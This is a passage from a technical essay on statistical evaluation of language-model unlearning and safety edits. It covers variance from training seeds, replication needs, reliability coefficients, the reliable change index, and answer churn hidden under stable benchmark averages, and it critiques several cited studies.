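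The best-known early result comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). The paper introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and an unlearning method called RMU. RMU scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on ordinary text. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

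MMLU's 14,000 questions give a precise score for a single unlearned model, but they can't show how much that score would change if the same method were run again.

### Ten runs on one model, or one run on each of ten

Training noise can enter an unlearning experiment through the random seed used to train the original model and through the seed used for the unlearning run. Researchers commonly train one model and repeat only the unlearning. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) tested in three domains whether this is enough.

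Their largest experiment was in image classification. They trained 75 copies of a small network, made each copy forget one class of images, and repeated the unlearning ten times per copy. They also tested a search-ranking model that several parties train together, using ten starting models with one unlearning run each. For language models, they used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on it with five different seeds, then ran unlearning once on each copy to make it forget 1% of the material.

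The table shows how much accuracy on the remaining image classes varied. The standard deviations are square roots of the published average variances. The last column is the paper's estimate of how many starting models a researcher needs for a 95% interval of ±0.5 points.

| Method | Variation from the starting model (points) | Variation from the unlearning run (points) | Starting models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
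| SSD, original code | 11.0 | 6.4 | 1,973 |
| SSD, corrected code | 9.6 | 0 | 1,429 |
| LFSSD, original code | 3.3 | 0.6 | 171 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| UNSIR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Random Labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

SSD and its variant LFSSD shrink the weights that matter most for the forgotten data. Their corrected forms involve no randomness, so repeating them on one model always gives the same result. However, running corrected SSD on a different starting network would typically change the score by about 10 points.

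With I starting models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

Var = (1/I) × (σ_start² + σ_unlearn²/J)

Extra unlearning runs shrink only the second term. With the original SSD code, ten unlearning runs on one starting model leave a standard error of 11.1 points, while one run on each of ten starting models leaves 4.0 points. Training a new starting model usually takes more compute than unlearning, so some repetition on each model can still be worthwhile. If training takes ten times as much compute and the two sources of variation are equal, the recommended number from Lanyon and colleagues' formula is four unlearning runs per starting model.

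Their general warning is stronger than this table supports, at least for retained ability. In four of the seven rows, neither source of variation exceeds half a point, and for UNSIR and Random Labels the unlearning run contributes more variation than the starting model. The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. For example, when corrected SSD removed a narrower class of images, the variation from the starting model was only about 0.8 points.

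Some of the noise came from a programming error. The original SSD and LFSSD code averaged the gradients in each batch of images before squaring them, but the method's formula squares them first. The result of the code therefore depended on how the images were shuffled. Correcting the error reduced LFSSD's variation from 3.3 points to 0.2.

The ranking experiment agrees with the image results for SSD, since scores varied much more across ten starting models than across ten unlearning runs on one. On TOFU, the spread in utility depended on the method. Lanyon and colleagues plot individual scores without standard deviations, but they report that single seeds covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes for some methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted answers steadily less likely.

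TOFU's utility measure may exaggerate that spread because it is the harmonic mean of several scores, which is close to zero whenever one of them is. Three scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.06 have an ordinary average of 0.42 but a harmonic mean of 0.15. The TOFU experiment also ran unlearning only once per starting model, so it can't separate the two sources of variation. It does show that the result of one gradient ascent run is a poor predictor of the next run's result.

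### Why other studies find little variation

*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) reports a more reassuring result, describing the spread across three seeds per model as small. The paper tests its method, EMDU, on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, language models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. EMDU trains the model to answer the unwanted questions as if it had never seen them.

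This doesn't contradict the image results. All three runs started from the same model, so the experiment measures only the variation from the unlearning run, which was small for most of the image methods too. For TOFU, Garber and Tirer could also have varied the starting model, since they themselves trained it on the invented authors. This isn't possible for knowledge a model picked up in its main training, such as facts about celebrities or viruses, because nobody will repeat that training with 75 seeds. The nearest substitute is to test the method on several released models.

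The kind of method probably matters as well. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, give a reason why gradient ascent is so unstable. They consider two linear regression models that have learned the same data in different orders, and so have slightly different weights. If Δ₀ is the difference before unlearning, the difference after t steps of gradient ascent is

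Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the forgotten data and the step size. In a direction where M scales vectors by 0.05, the gap grows by 5% per step and is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. The algebra is the same if the initial gap comes from a random seed.

They found similar divergence in language models. They trained each of five models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had every version unlearn one dataset. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems differed between orders by up to 24 points for Llama2-13B and 28 for Qwen2.5-14B. GSM8K has over 1,300 test problems, too many for question sampling to explain gaps that large. But they did only one run per order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from ordinary seed noise. Reordering whole datasets is also probably a bigger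 disturbance than changing a seed.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that also train on data the model should retain, which pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. EMDU trains on such data on TOFU. It also uses a fixed set of target probabilities, which gives training an end point, whereas gradient ascent can keep lowering an answer's probability indefinitely. Both features should make EMDU's results more repeatable.

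A third explanation is that three runs are too few to show that variation is small. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using ordinary training rather than unlearning. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. If they had run only the first and third seeds, they would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

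The standard deviation of those scores is 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. For any three runs, that interval extends from about half the observed standard deviation to more than six times it, so an observed standard deviation of 0.5 points is compatible with a true one of about 3 points.

The low score was partly a formatting problem. In that run, 41% of responses lacked the final answer line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The share of reasoning written in Greek was the same in all three runs, so training noise can be large for one measure and negligible for another. Before running this check, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets, and all of those differences were smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds.

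### Why more questions can't replace more runs

Suppose a researcher repeats an edit R times and tests every resulting model on the same N items. The change that run r causes on item i has four parts:

D_ri = δ + t_r + u_i + e_ri

The first, δ, is the method's true average effect. The second, t_r, is the luck of the training run and shifts all the items together. The third, u_i, is the extent to which this item is more or less affected than others, and e_ri is whatever remains, including randomness in the answers. If the parts are independent, averaging over all runs and items gives

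Var(average change) = σ_t²/R + σ_u²/N + σ_e²/(R·N)

The last term is usually small, so the variance is roughly the training variance divided by the number of runs, R, plus the item variance divided by the number of items, N. Adding items reduces only the item part, so the standard error can't fall below σ_t/√R however many items the test has.

The next table shows the results for a training standard deviation of 1 point. The item noise is based on an edit that changes 4% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, one of the rates considered earlier for the refusal edit. The last column is for unlimited questions and an observed standard deviation of exactly 1 point.

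| Runs | Standard error with 1,000 items (points) | Standard error with 14,000 items (points) | t critical value | Average change needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.30 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.26 | 0.7 |

With a single training run, using 14 times as many questions lowers the standard error only from 1.2 to 1.0. Using ten training runs and the smaller test lowers it to 0.7.

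The critical values come from the t distribution and replace the usual 1.96 when the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. With three runs, that estimate is so uncertain that the average change must be at least 4.30 standard errors from zero. One run gives no estimate of training noise, so its last two columns are empty. If earlier work provided a reliable standard deviation of 1 point, the researcher would need a change of only 2.0 points with one run, or 1.1 with three.

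By the same calculation, if the method really lowers the score by 1 point on average, the chance of detecting the loss is less than one in five with three runs and about four in five with ten.

Comparing two methods takes more runs, because both have training noise. From their standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 6.3-point difference with 90% power takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point difference takes about 40. They lacked the resources to do either for a model of that size. Small models take less time, and Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to train each new starting model for TOFU.

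### Claims about a model and claims about a method

The number of training runs a study needs depends on whether its conclusion is about one model or about the unlearning method. Someone deciding whether to use a particular unlearned model only needs to know what that model can do, so a single run and a large enough test are sufficient. Someone deciding whether to apply the method to another model needs to know what the method usually does, which takes repeated runs.

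Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell by 1 point after RMU. If 4 to 12% of answers changed, the standard error of that fall on 14,000 questions is between 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the unlearned model almost certainly lost a little general knowledge. But if scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, RMU's average effect on Zephyr-7B could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1.

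*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about this limit. Its method, GraphSU, unlearns the training examples a user wants deleted and partly unlearns related ones. The paper compares GraphSU with Seed-Only, an otherwise identical method that unlearns only the requested examples. On 736 new questions about the deleted facts, 75.7% of Seed-Only's answers revealed the deleted information, compared with 62.1% of GraphSU's, a difference of 13.6 percentage points (95% interval 9.0 to 18.3).

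That interval comes from resampling the deleted facts, so it describes two particular models. Khan and colleagues state that they used one training seed, do not present the resampling as variation between seeds, and list sensitivity to the seed as a limitation. As a hypothetical example, if each method's results varied between runs by 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, the interval for the difference between the methods would be about 0.5 to 27 points.

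Their utility results are more fragile. When the task was to delete whole answers, GraphSU scored 42.4 and Seed-Only 39.1 for word overlap with the correct answers on the retained questions. If each method's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of just 1.2 points, that gap would not be statistically significant. When the task was to delete only part of each answer, GraphSU scored 55.1 and Seed-Only 3.2. That gap must reflect a real difference between the two trained models, because the Seed-Only model had practically stopped giving correct answers. But a single run can't show whether Seed-Only training would produce this result every time or did so by chance.

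Garber and Tirer repeated runs of their own method but not of the competing methods. On TOFU, LLaDA-8B reproduced 80% of the wording of the retained answers after EMDU and 47% after MDU, an earlier method. With one run of each, training noise could explain that 33-point gap only if the standard deviation between runs were at least 12 points. That much noise is unlikely for methods that also train on retained data, but the image experiments show it is possible.

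Picking the best of several noisy runs also tends to favor lucky ones. Garber and Tirer tried several learning rates and training lengths for each method, and reported the setting with the best balance of forgetting and retention. They ran extra seeds for EMDU, which helps guard against this problem, but not for the other methods. Even someone interested only in the chosen model should test it on new questions, because its scores on the questions used to choose it will be too high.

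### Losses close to the deleted knowledge

A stable average can also hide damage in the subjects closest to the deleted material. A model that has unlearned how to make a virus more dangerous may also have forgotten harmless virology. Li, Pan and colleagues found that RMU lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions much more than on its college biology and college computer science questions.

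Such a loss barely changes MMLU's overall score. Only 166 of its 14,000 questions are about virology, so a 25-point fall on them would lower the total by 0.3 points. A developer who saw only the total would probably report that general knowledge was intact.

Garber and Tirer's test is clearer because they measured related knowledge before and after unlearning. They used RWKU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget a famous person, such as Stephen King, but keep related facts. They made the model unlearn ten people, one at a time, starting from the original model each time. The table gives the average change after EMDU, calculated from their results.

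| Test | LLaDA-8B (points) | Dream-7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Related facts, direct questions | −4.9 | −12.0 |
| Related facts, reworded or requiring reasoning | −10.2 | −20.9 |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | −1.4 | −8.6 |
| MMLU | +3.9 | +1.0 |

Dream-7B lost more than half its original score on the harder questions about related facts, although on MMLU alone, unlearning seems to have done no harm, or even some good. The other six methods in the comparison did similar local damage. Across all seven methods, two models and two kinds of question, all 28 scores for related facts fell, while MMLU fell in eight of 14 cases and rose in six. The 28 results aren't independent, but a fall in every one is hard to attribute to chance. The models had no retained data to train on in this experiment, which probably made the damage worse.

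Part of the loss may come from empty answers rather than missing knowledge. EMDU made the model return an empty answer to 35 to 60% of the RWKU questions about the people it was meant to forget, and it may have had the same effect on questions about related facts. Counting the empty answers to those related questions would show how much of the loss they explain.

The MMLU gains are even less trustworthy. Unlearning facts about a celebrity is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of chemistry or law. The scorer took the first character of each response as the answer, so it counted "Answer: C" as a choice of A. LLaDA-8B often answers in that form, and moving the cue "Answer:" to a different place in the prompt changed the unedited model's score from 40% to 68%. Unlearning could easily have slightly changed how often the model answers that way. The test also seems to have had only about 100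 questions, since the published scores for the unedited models are all whole percentages. On a test of that length, a 3.9-point rise is less than one standard error by Wang's rule of thumb.

GraphSU deliberately weakens knowledge near its target, so its local effects are especially important to check. Khan and colleagues separate the retained questions into those near the deleted facts and those far from them. When the task was to delete whole answers, GraphSU beat Seed-Only by 10.0 points on the distant questions but only 1.0 on the nearby ones, so nearly all its advantage in utility came from material at little risk. GraphSU scored 51.1 on the distant questions and 32.8 on the nearby ones. Without the original model's scores on both sets, we can't conclude that GraphSU damaged nearby knowledge more, because the nearby questions may have been harder from the start.

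A model can also meet a utility limit on average but exceed it on some questions. Khan and colleagues counted utility as acceptable if the model's perplexity on the correct answers to retained questions was 10 or less. One version of GraphSU had an overall perplexity of 9.95, but its perplexity on questions near the deleted facts was 11.54.

Before unlearning, developers can choose a set of harmless questions close to the target, then report the score on that set separately to look for such losses. The set has to be large enough to detect them. By the rule of thumb for paired single runs, MMLU's 166 virology questions are enough to reliably detect a loss of about 11 points, but detecting a 5-point loss takes about 780 questions. To show that the loss is selective, researchers also need to test whether scores fall more near the target than elsewhere.

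Showing that a method harms some subjects more than others also requires repeated runs, because training noise can be larger in one subject than in the average. In the Greek experiment, the unlucky seed lowered the overall score by less than 8 points but the logic score by about 20. A developer who looked only at that run could have wrongly concluded that the method was especially harmful to logic.

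## Changes hidden under a stable average: reliability coefficients and the reliable change index

A model can keep the same score after an edit while getting different questions right. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers briefly trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions, with two seeds, and tested it on 512 items from each of four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy changed by only 0.05 percentage points. These changed answers are called discordant answers or flips, and the share of items that flip is called churn.

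Churn of 7% could mean that the model lost some knowledge and gained other knowledge, or only that it answered uncertain questions differently the second time. Psychologists have the same problem when a patient's score changes after therapy. They usually use the reliable change index, which depends on the test's reliability.

### What a reliability coefficient measures

Classical test theory treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

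X = T + E

Reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability from how well the parts of a test agree. They can split the items into two halves, score each test-taker on both, and correlate the results. That gives the reliability r of a half-length test. The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts the reliability of a test n times as long:

r_n = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

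For a split test n is 2, so halves that correlate at 0.96 imply a reliability of 0.98 for the whole.

Cronbach's alpha uses all the items at once. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gives the formula for k items, where σ_i² is the variance of item i across test-takers and σ_X² is the variance of their total scores:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσ_i² / σ_X²)

If item scores were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. When test-takers who do well on one item also do well on others, the total varies more and alpha rises. KR-20 is the same formula for right-or-wrong items, whose variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly. Suppose a test has 100 questions with a variance of 0.2 each, and models' total scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The item variances sum to 20 and the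 total variance is 225, so KR-20 is 0.92. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the test would have to be a little over four times as long to reach a reliability of 0.98.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) puts the usual reliability benchmark for established human tests at 0.70 to 0.90. Language models easily reach such values. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), alpha for four personality-like traits ranged from 0.930 to 0.974.

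### Why 0.98 is not enough for one edited model

The standard error of measurement converts reliability back into points:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and a reliability of 0.98, the SEM is 15 × √0.02, or 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 times that, or 3.0 points, so one model's score has to change by about 5.9 points to exceed measurement error at the 5% level. Most reported side effects of safety edits are smaller than that.

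The coefficient is high because the models differ so much from one another. With the same error, the same test would have a reliability of 0.82 for models whose scores had a spread of 5 points, and 0.50 for a spread of 3 points. A developer comparing several edited copies of one model is working with roughly that narrow a spread, so a coefficient from a diverse set of models is little evidence of whether the test can tell the copies apart.

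When reliability is close to 1, small differences in it also correspond to large differences in precision. Doubling the length of the test raises its reliability only from 0.98 to 0.99, but lowers the required change from 5.9 to about 4.2 points.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example of how much the coefficient depends on the material being graded. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a set of responses, KR-20 for its verdicts was 0.5223. Error-free verdicts on the same responses had a KR-20 of 0.5231, so the coefficient did not measure the judge's accuracy.

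For a safety edit, the threshold of 5.9 points is usually too strict. Alpha and KR-20 count a model's particular strengths and gaps, such as knowing contract law but not Roman law, as error. An edited copy keeps most of these strengths and gaps, and the ones it keeps cancel in a paired comparison. At 50% accuracy, a test with an SEM of 2.1 points has about 556 questions. If an edit changes 4% of the answers on that test, the paired standard error is 0.85 points instead of 3.0, and a change of 1.7 points is significant. The paired test is therefore the better choice for the average when item-level results are available. Reliability is more useful for examining what happened to each individual case, which the paired test doesn't address.

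### The reliable change index

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, were dissatisfied with therapy trials that reported only group averages, because an average doesn't show which patients got better. Their index divides a patient's change by the standard error of a difference:

RCI = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff, where S_diff = √(2 × SEM²)

In Jacobson and Truax's example, scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 and the test has a reliability of 0.80, so S_diff is 4.74. A patient who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16, which is above the threshold of 1.96, so error alone is unlikely to explain the change. But 47.5 is still below 50, the midpoint between the averages of the clinical group and the healthy population. Jacobson and Truax treated whether a patient had changed and whether the patient had recovered as separate questions.

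The index assumes that without an intervention, scores would change only through measurement error. But in *Effectiveness of a manual dexterity training program to improve executive functioning*, 5 of 25 untrained preschool children showed "reliable" improvement on a dexterity test, when error alone should have produced fewer than one. Practice or growing older could have raised their scores. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used an untreated control group to estimate measurement error. For an edited model, the equivalent controls are a second run of the original model and an edit in a random direction.

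### Questions in place of patients

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to language models by treating each benchmark question as a patient. The paper compared ordinary successive versions of models, not safety edits, pairing Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times at a temperature of 0.7. A question's score is the share of its ten answers that were right.

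Many questions couldn't show a change, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Cacioli excluded these and classified the rest.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Questions excluded | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Questions remaining | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 (33.7%) | 306 (46.9%) |
| Reliably deteriorated | 270 (28.4%) | 254 (39.0%) |
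| No reliable change | 361 (37.9%) | 92 (14.1%) |

The gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points came with hundreds of changes in each direction. Cacioli reports no reliable change on 78.7% of all 2,000 questions with Llama and 72.0% with Qwen, counting the excluded questions.

The Llama figures are inconsistent. The table implies 591 changed questions, but 21.3% of 2,000 is 426, and the excluded questions can't explain the gap because their scores didn't change. For the remaining questions, Cacioli's own table gives a churn of 44.7%, which matches 426, but also the two percentages that add up to 62.1%.

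### Two answers in ten

The discrepancy probably comes from the standard error, the weakest part of the method. Cacioli uses the same S_diff for every question in a pair of models, 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. Multiplied by 1.96, these give thresholds of 0.17 and 0.11. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so in both pairs a question counts as changed if the number of correct answers out of ten rises or falls by at least two.

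That is a small difference for a question the model is unsure about. At a true accuracy of 0.5, the binomial standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or 0.22. This is more than two and a half times the value used for Llama. The next table gives the calculated chance of flagging a question when the model has not changed.

| True chance of a right answer | Standard error of the difference | Flagged at two answers in ten | Flagged at three in ten |
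|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 46% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 24% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 1% | under 0.1% |

A test at the 5% level should flag no more than 5% of unchanged cases, but the reliable change index can flag more when it assumes a constant standard error. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, describe this problem in tests for people, where the index is too lenient in the middle of the scale and too strict at the ends.

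Even as an average, 0.085 is too low. For answers marked right or wrong, a model's accuracy and reliability determine the SEM. Llama 3's accuracy of 37.0% and reliability of 0.973 imply an SEM of 0.071, but the published value is 0.058. The published value seems to combine the reliability of all 2,000 questions with the narrower spread of the 952 that remained, which is the mistake described above of applying a coefficient from a varied group to a more uniform one. Using all 2,000 questions for both gives an S_diff of 0.106 and a threshold of 0.21, so a question has to change by at least three answers in ten to count, which would explain the smaller count of 426. For Qwen, the corrected threshold is 0.12, which still requires a change of two answers in ten, and its two counts agree.

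### What the replies to this objection achieve

Cacioli acknowledges that a single standard error is a simplification and reports that separate values for each difficulty level flag even more changes, "suggesting the global analysis is conservative". That conclusion doesn't follow from the higher count. Standard errors are smallest for very easy and very hard questions, so separate values would let smaller changes count there. The total could rise even if false alarms fell among questions of medium difficulty.

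The second reply is a permutation test, in which Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted the improvements and deteriorations each time. For Llama, 95% of shuffles gave at most 229 improvements, and the limit for deteriorations was the same. The observed 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceed it. For Qwen, the limit was 299, so the 306 improvements exceed it but the 254 deteriorations don't.

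These limits probably show how unevenly a fixed number of changes could split between gains and losses by chance, not how many changes noise would produce. Swapping the two versions' answers to a question turns a gain into an equal loss, so the total number of changes stays fixed and only the split varies, as in a series of coin tosses. With 560 changes, 95% of such splits have at most 299 on a given side, which is exactly the published limit for Qwen. With 426 changes, the limit is about 230, nearly the same as the published 229 for Llama.

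If so, the shuffling tests whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, much as McNemar's test does. Qwen's 254 deteriorations may all be real, since the result shows only that they had no surplus over improvements. This would also mean that improvements and deteriorations can't both exceed the limit if they are counted by the same rule. For Llama, the limit seems to come from the stricter rule and the observed counts from the looser one. The stricter rule gives 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, neither of which exceeds the limit of 229.

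Comparing two sets of ten answers from the same model would measure the noise directly. Without that comparison, the published reliabilities give a rough estimate. If the two Llama models did not differ, about 225 to 300 of the 952 questions would still have changed by at least two answers in ten, and about 90 to 120 by at least three. The observed counts are 591 and 426, so much of the change is real, but the two-answer threshold also counts many changes that are only noise.

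The size of the changes is stronger evidence of real change than their number. The average absolute change on the 952 Llama questions was 0.31. The average squared change is therefore at least 0.31², or 0.096, and sampling error accounts for only about 0.024 of that. The square root of the remainder is 0.27, so the typical real change was at least 27 percentage points per question. The same calculation for Qwen gives 66 points. Neither estimate depends on deciding which questions "reliably" changed.

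Cacioli suggests a beta-binomial model as a better alternative. It assumes that the true chances of success follow a beta distribution across questions, and that the number of right answers to each question is binomial. Each question then has its own margin of error. With a distribution fitted to Llama 3's accuracy and reliability, the estimated change for a question that goes from five right answers to seven is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.20, or about one standard error from zero. The same change scores 2.4 on Cacioli's index. The model would still need a correction for testing hundreds of questions at once.

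### Single runs and regression toward the mean

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual method of taking one answer per question at temperature 0. The single answers changed on 329 questions, but the index classified 83 of these (25%) as unchanged. The index classified 425 questions as changed, including 179 (42%) on which the single answers did not change.

The abstract describes the first result as falsely flagging "25% of unchanged items", but that percentage uses the wrong denominator. The index classified 1,572 questions as unchanged, and 83 is about 5% of those. The 179 questions are also not necessarily errors of the single-answer method, because a model whose chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.6 may still give the right answer at temperature 0, and some of the 179 will be false alarms by the index.

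Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question because that is enough for a reliability of about 0.90. One answer from Llama 3 has a reliability of 0.78, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.91 for three answers and 0.97 for ten. But these coefficients are high mainly because the questions range from trivial to impossible. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, then with three answers only a complete reversal, from none right to all three or the opposite, would be unusual enough to stand out.

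Whether a question improved or deteriorated depended heavily on its starting score. Of the 454 questions that Llama 3 initially got right in at most two of ten attempts, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Of the 187 that it got right in at least eight, 105 deteriorated and none improved. This is regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. It can easily be mistaken for the effect of an edit that helps with hard questions and harms performance on easy ones.

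Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a question at eight out of ten can't improve by three. Luck contributes surprisingly little. Jacobson and Truax estimate a true score by pulling the observed one toward the group's mean M:

Estimated true score = r × X + (1 − r) × M

For a question that Llama 3 got right ten times out of ten, this gives 0.973 + 0.027 × 0.37, or 0.98. Luck would therefore explain an average fall of only 0.02 on such questions, while falls of 0.5 were common among the changed ones. The rest comes from real differences between the versions, which can only appear as losses on questions with perfect scores.

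Cacioli argues correctly that regression can't explain why Llama lost ground in physics and Qwen in law, but Llama's loss is better established. In law, Qwen had 0.80 improvements for every deterioration. By the coin-toss reasoning, that ratio is significant only if at least 312 of Qwen's 560 changed questions were about law, more than twice an equal share. Llama's ratio of 0.66 in physics would be significant with only 92 changed questions, less than an equal share. But physics was the worst of Llama's four subjects, so some of the apparent loss may come from singling out the worst result.

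### Flips need a baseline

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all items that an old image classifier got right and its replacement got wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) extended flip counting to compressed language models, where accuracy typically moved by 2% or less while 5% or more of the answers changed.

The largest count so far is also about compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but 128 of these had flips, and the median churn across all 145 was 7.2%.

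When flips are equally likely in both directions, the ratio rises with the length of the test because the flips cancel more completely. With 12% churn and no true loss, a test of about 110 questions would produce a ratio of 5.4 by chance. Churn is more informative, provided there is a baseline to compare it with. Like Kübler and colleagues, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) provides one by rerunning the uncompressed model. Its reruns use different batch sizes and question orders.

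Guessing also causes flips. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tried to subtract its contribution from nearly 30 comparisons of models before and after further training. On a test with k options, they estimate the share of answers that went from right to wrong by chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses, and the second is the overall error rate afterwards.

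The correction is too small if the model guesses anew on each run. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions because it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest, with lucky guesses adding the other 6.7%. If the unchanged model takes the test again, it will miss three quarters of the questions it had guessed correctly, so 5% of all answers will go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it applies the overall error rate of 20% to questions on which the model is wrong 75% of the time. Running the original model a second time would capture this effect without any assumption about guessing.

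Percentages of churn are comparable only if they have the same denominator. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that mild compression turned 22 to 35% of previously correct answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, into wrong ones, whereas the 3.56% for Qwen3-4B is a share of all items. The same number of losses is a larger percentage of the correct answers than of all items, especially when the original accuracy was low.

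### Flips after safety training

Safety researchers have mostly counted flips in the behaviour they were training rather than in unrelated abilities. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained model's response better than the original's on 50.0% of prompts and worse on 32.2%. On CVALUES, a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, the trained model's responses were better on 28.7% of prompts and worse on 53.6%. After the researchers added a penalty that pulled the model back toward the original wherever it was getting worse, its CVALUES responses were better on 51.4% and worse on 28.0%.

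Some responses judged "worse" are not real losses, because the judge would often prefer one of two responses even if both came from the same model. The results table does not include such a comparison. The effect of the penalty is better evidence, because the same judge evaluated both trained models.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on two preferences in turn and measured how strongly it favoured the better response in each pair. With one safety dataset, training for helpfulness left accuracy on harmlessness almost unchanged, at 95.9% compared with 95.6%. Across their datasets, they found that averages could hide preferences that strengthened for some pairs and weakened for others. They sorted the pairs into quarters by the strength of the preference after the first stage, so regression toward the mean will tend to weaken the strongest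 quarter and strengthen the weakest. This applies even though their scoring involves no random sampling, because regression occurs whenever two sets of scores are imperfectly correlated.

Opposite changes within a single benchmark can offset each other. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested an edit meant to reduce bias, using BBQ, which asks questions about social groups. In half of the questions, the text gives the answer, and in the other half it doesn't, so "unknown" is correct. On the questions about age, the edit raised accuracy from 2.1% to 34.8% where "unknown" was correct but lowered it from 65.4% to 47.5% where the text gave the answer. Averaging the two halves gives a gain of about 7 points, which hides the lower accuracy on questions the model could have answered from the text.

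A stable average can also hide refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge and found that later stages of safety training increased refusals without lowering accuracy on the questions the models still answered. A tally of flips should therefore list refusals separately.

There is less evidence about unrelated abilities. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that, after a refusal edit, nearly equal numbers of answers on capability tests changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The interval for the change in MMLU score still included a loss of 3.7 points.

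Some damage shows up only when the questions change. The unlearning method RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only 1 point. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) tested RMU by replacing one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. The original model generally did slightly better, since the new option was easy to rule out, but the unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28%. Counting flipped answers on the standard questions would not have revealed this damage either.

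### What churn would add to an unchanged average

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) concludes that its safety method carries no notable "safety tax" because average scores over seven benchmarks fell by only 2 to 4 points. The model could have lost a few correct answers and gained none, or lost many and gained nearly as many. In the second case, its answers would have changed far more than its average score did, and some users might notice losses that others wouldn't.

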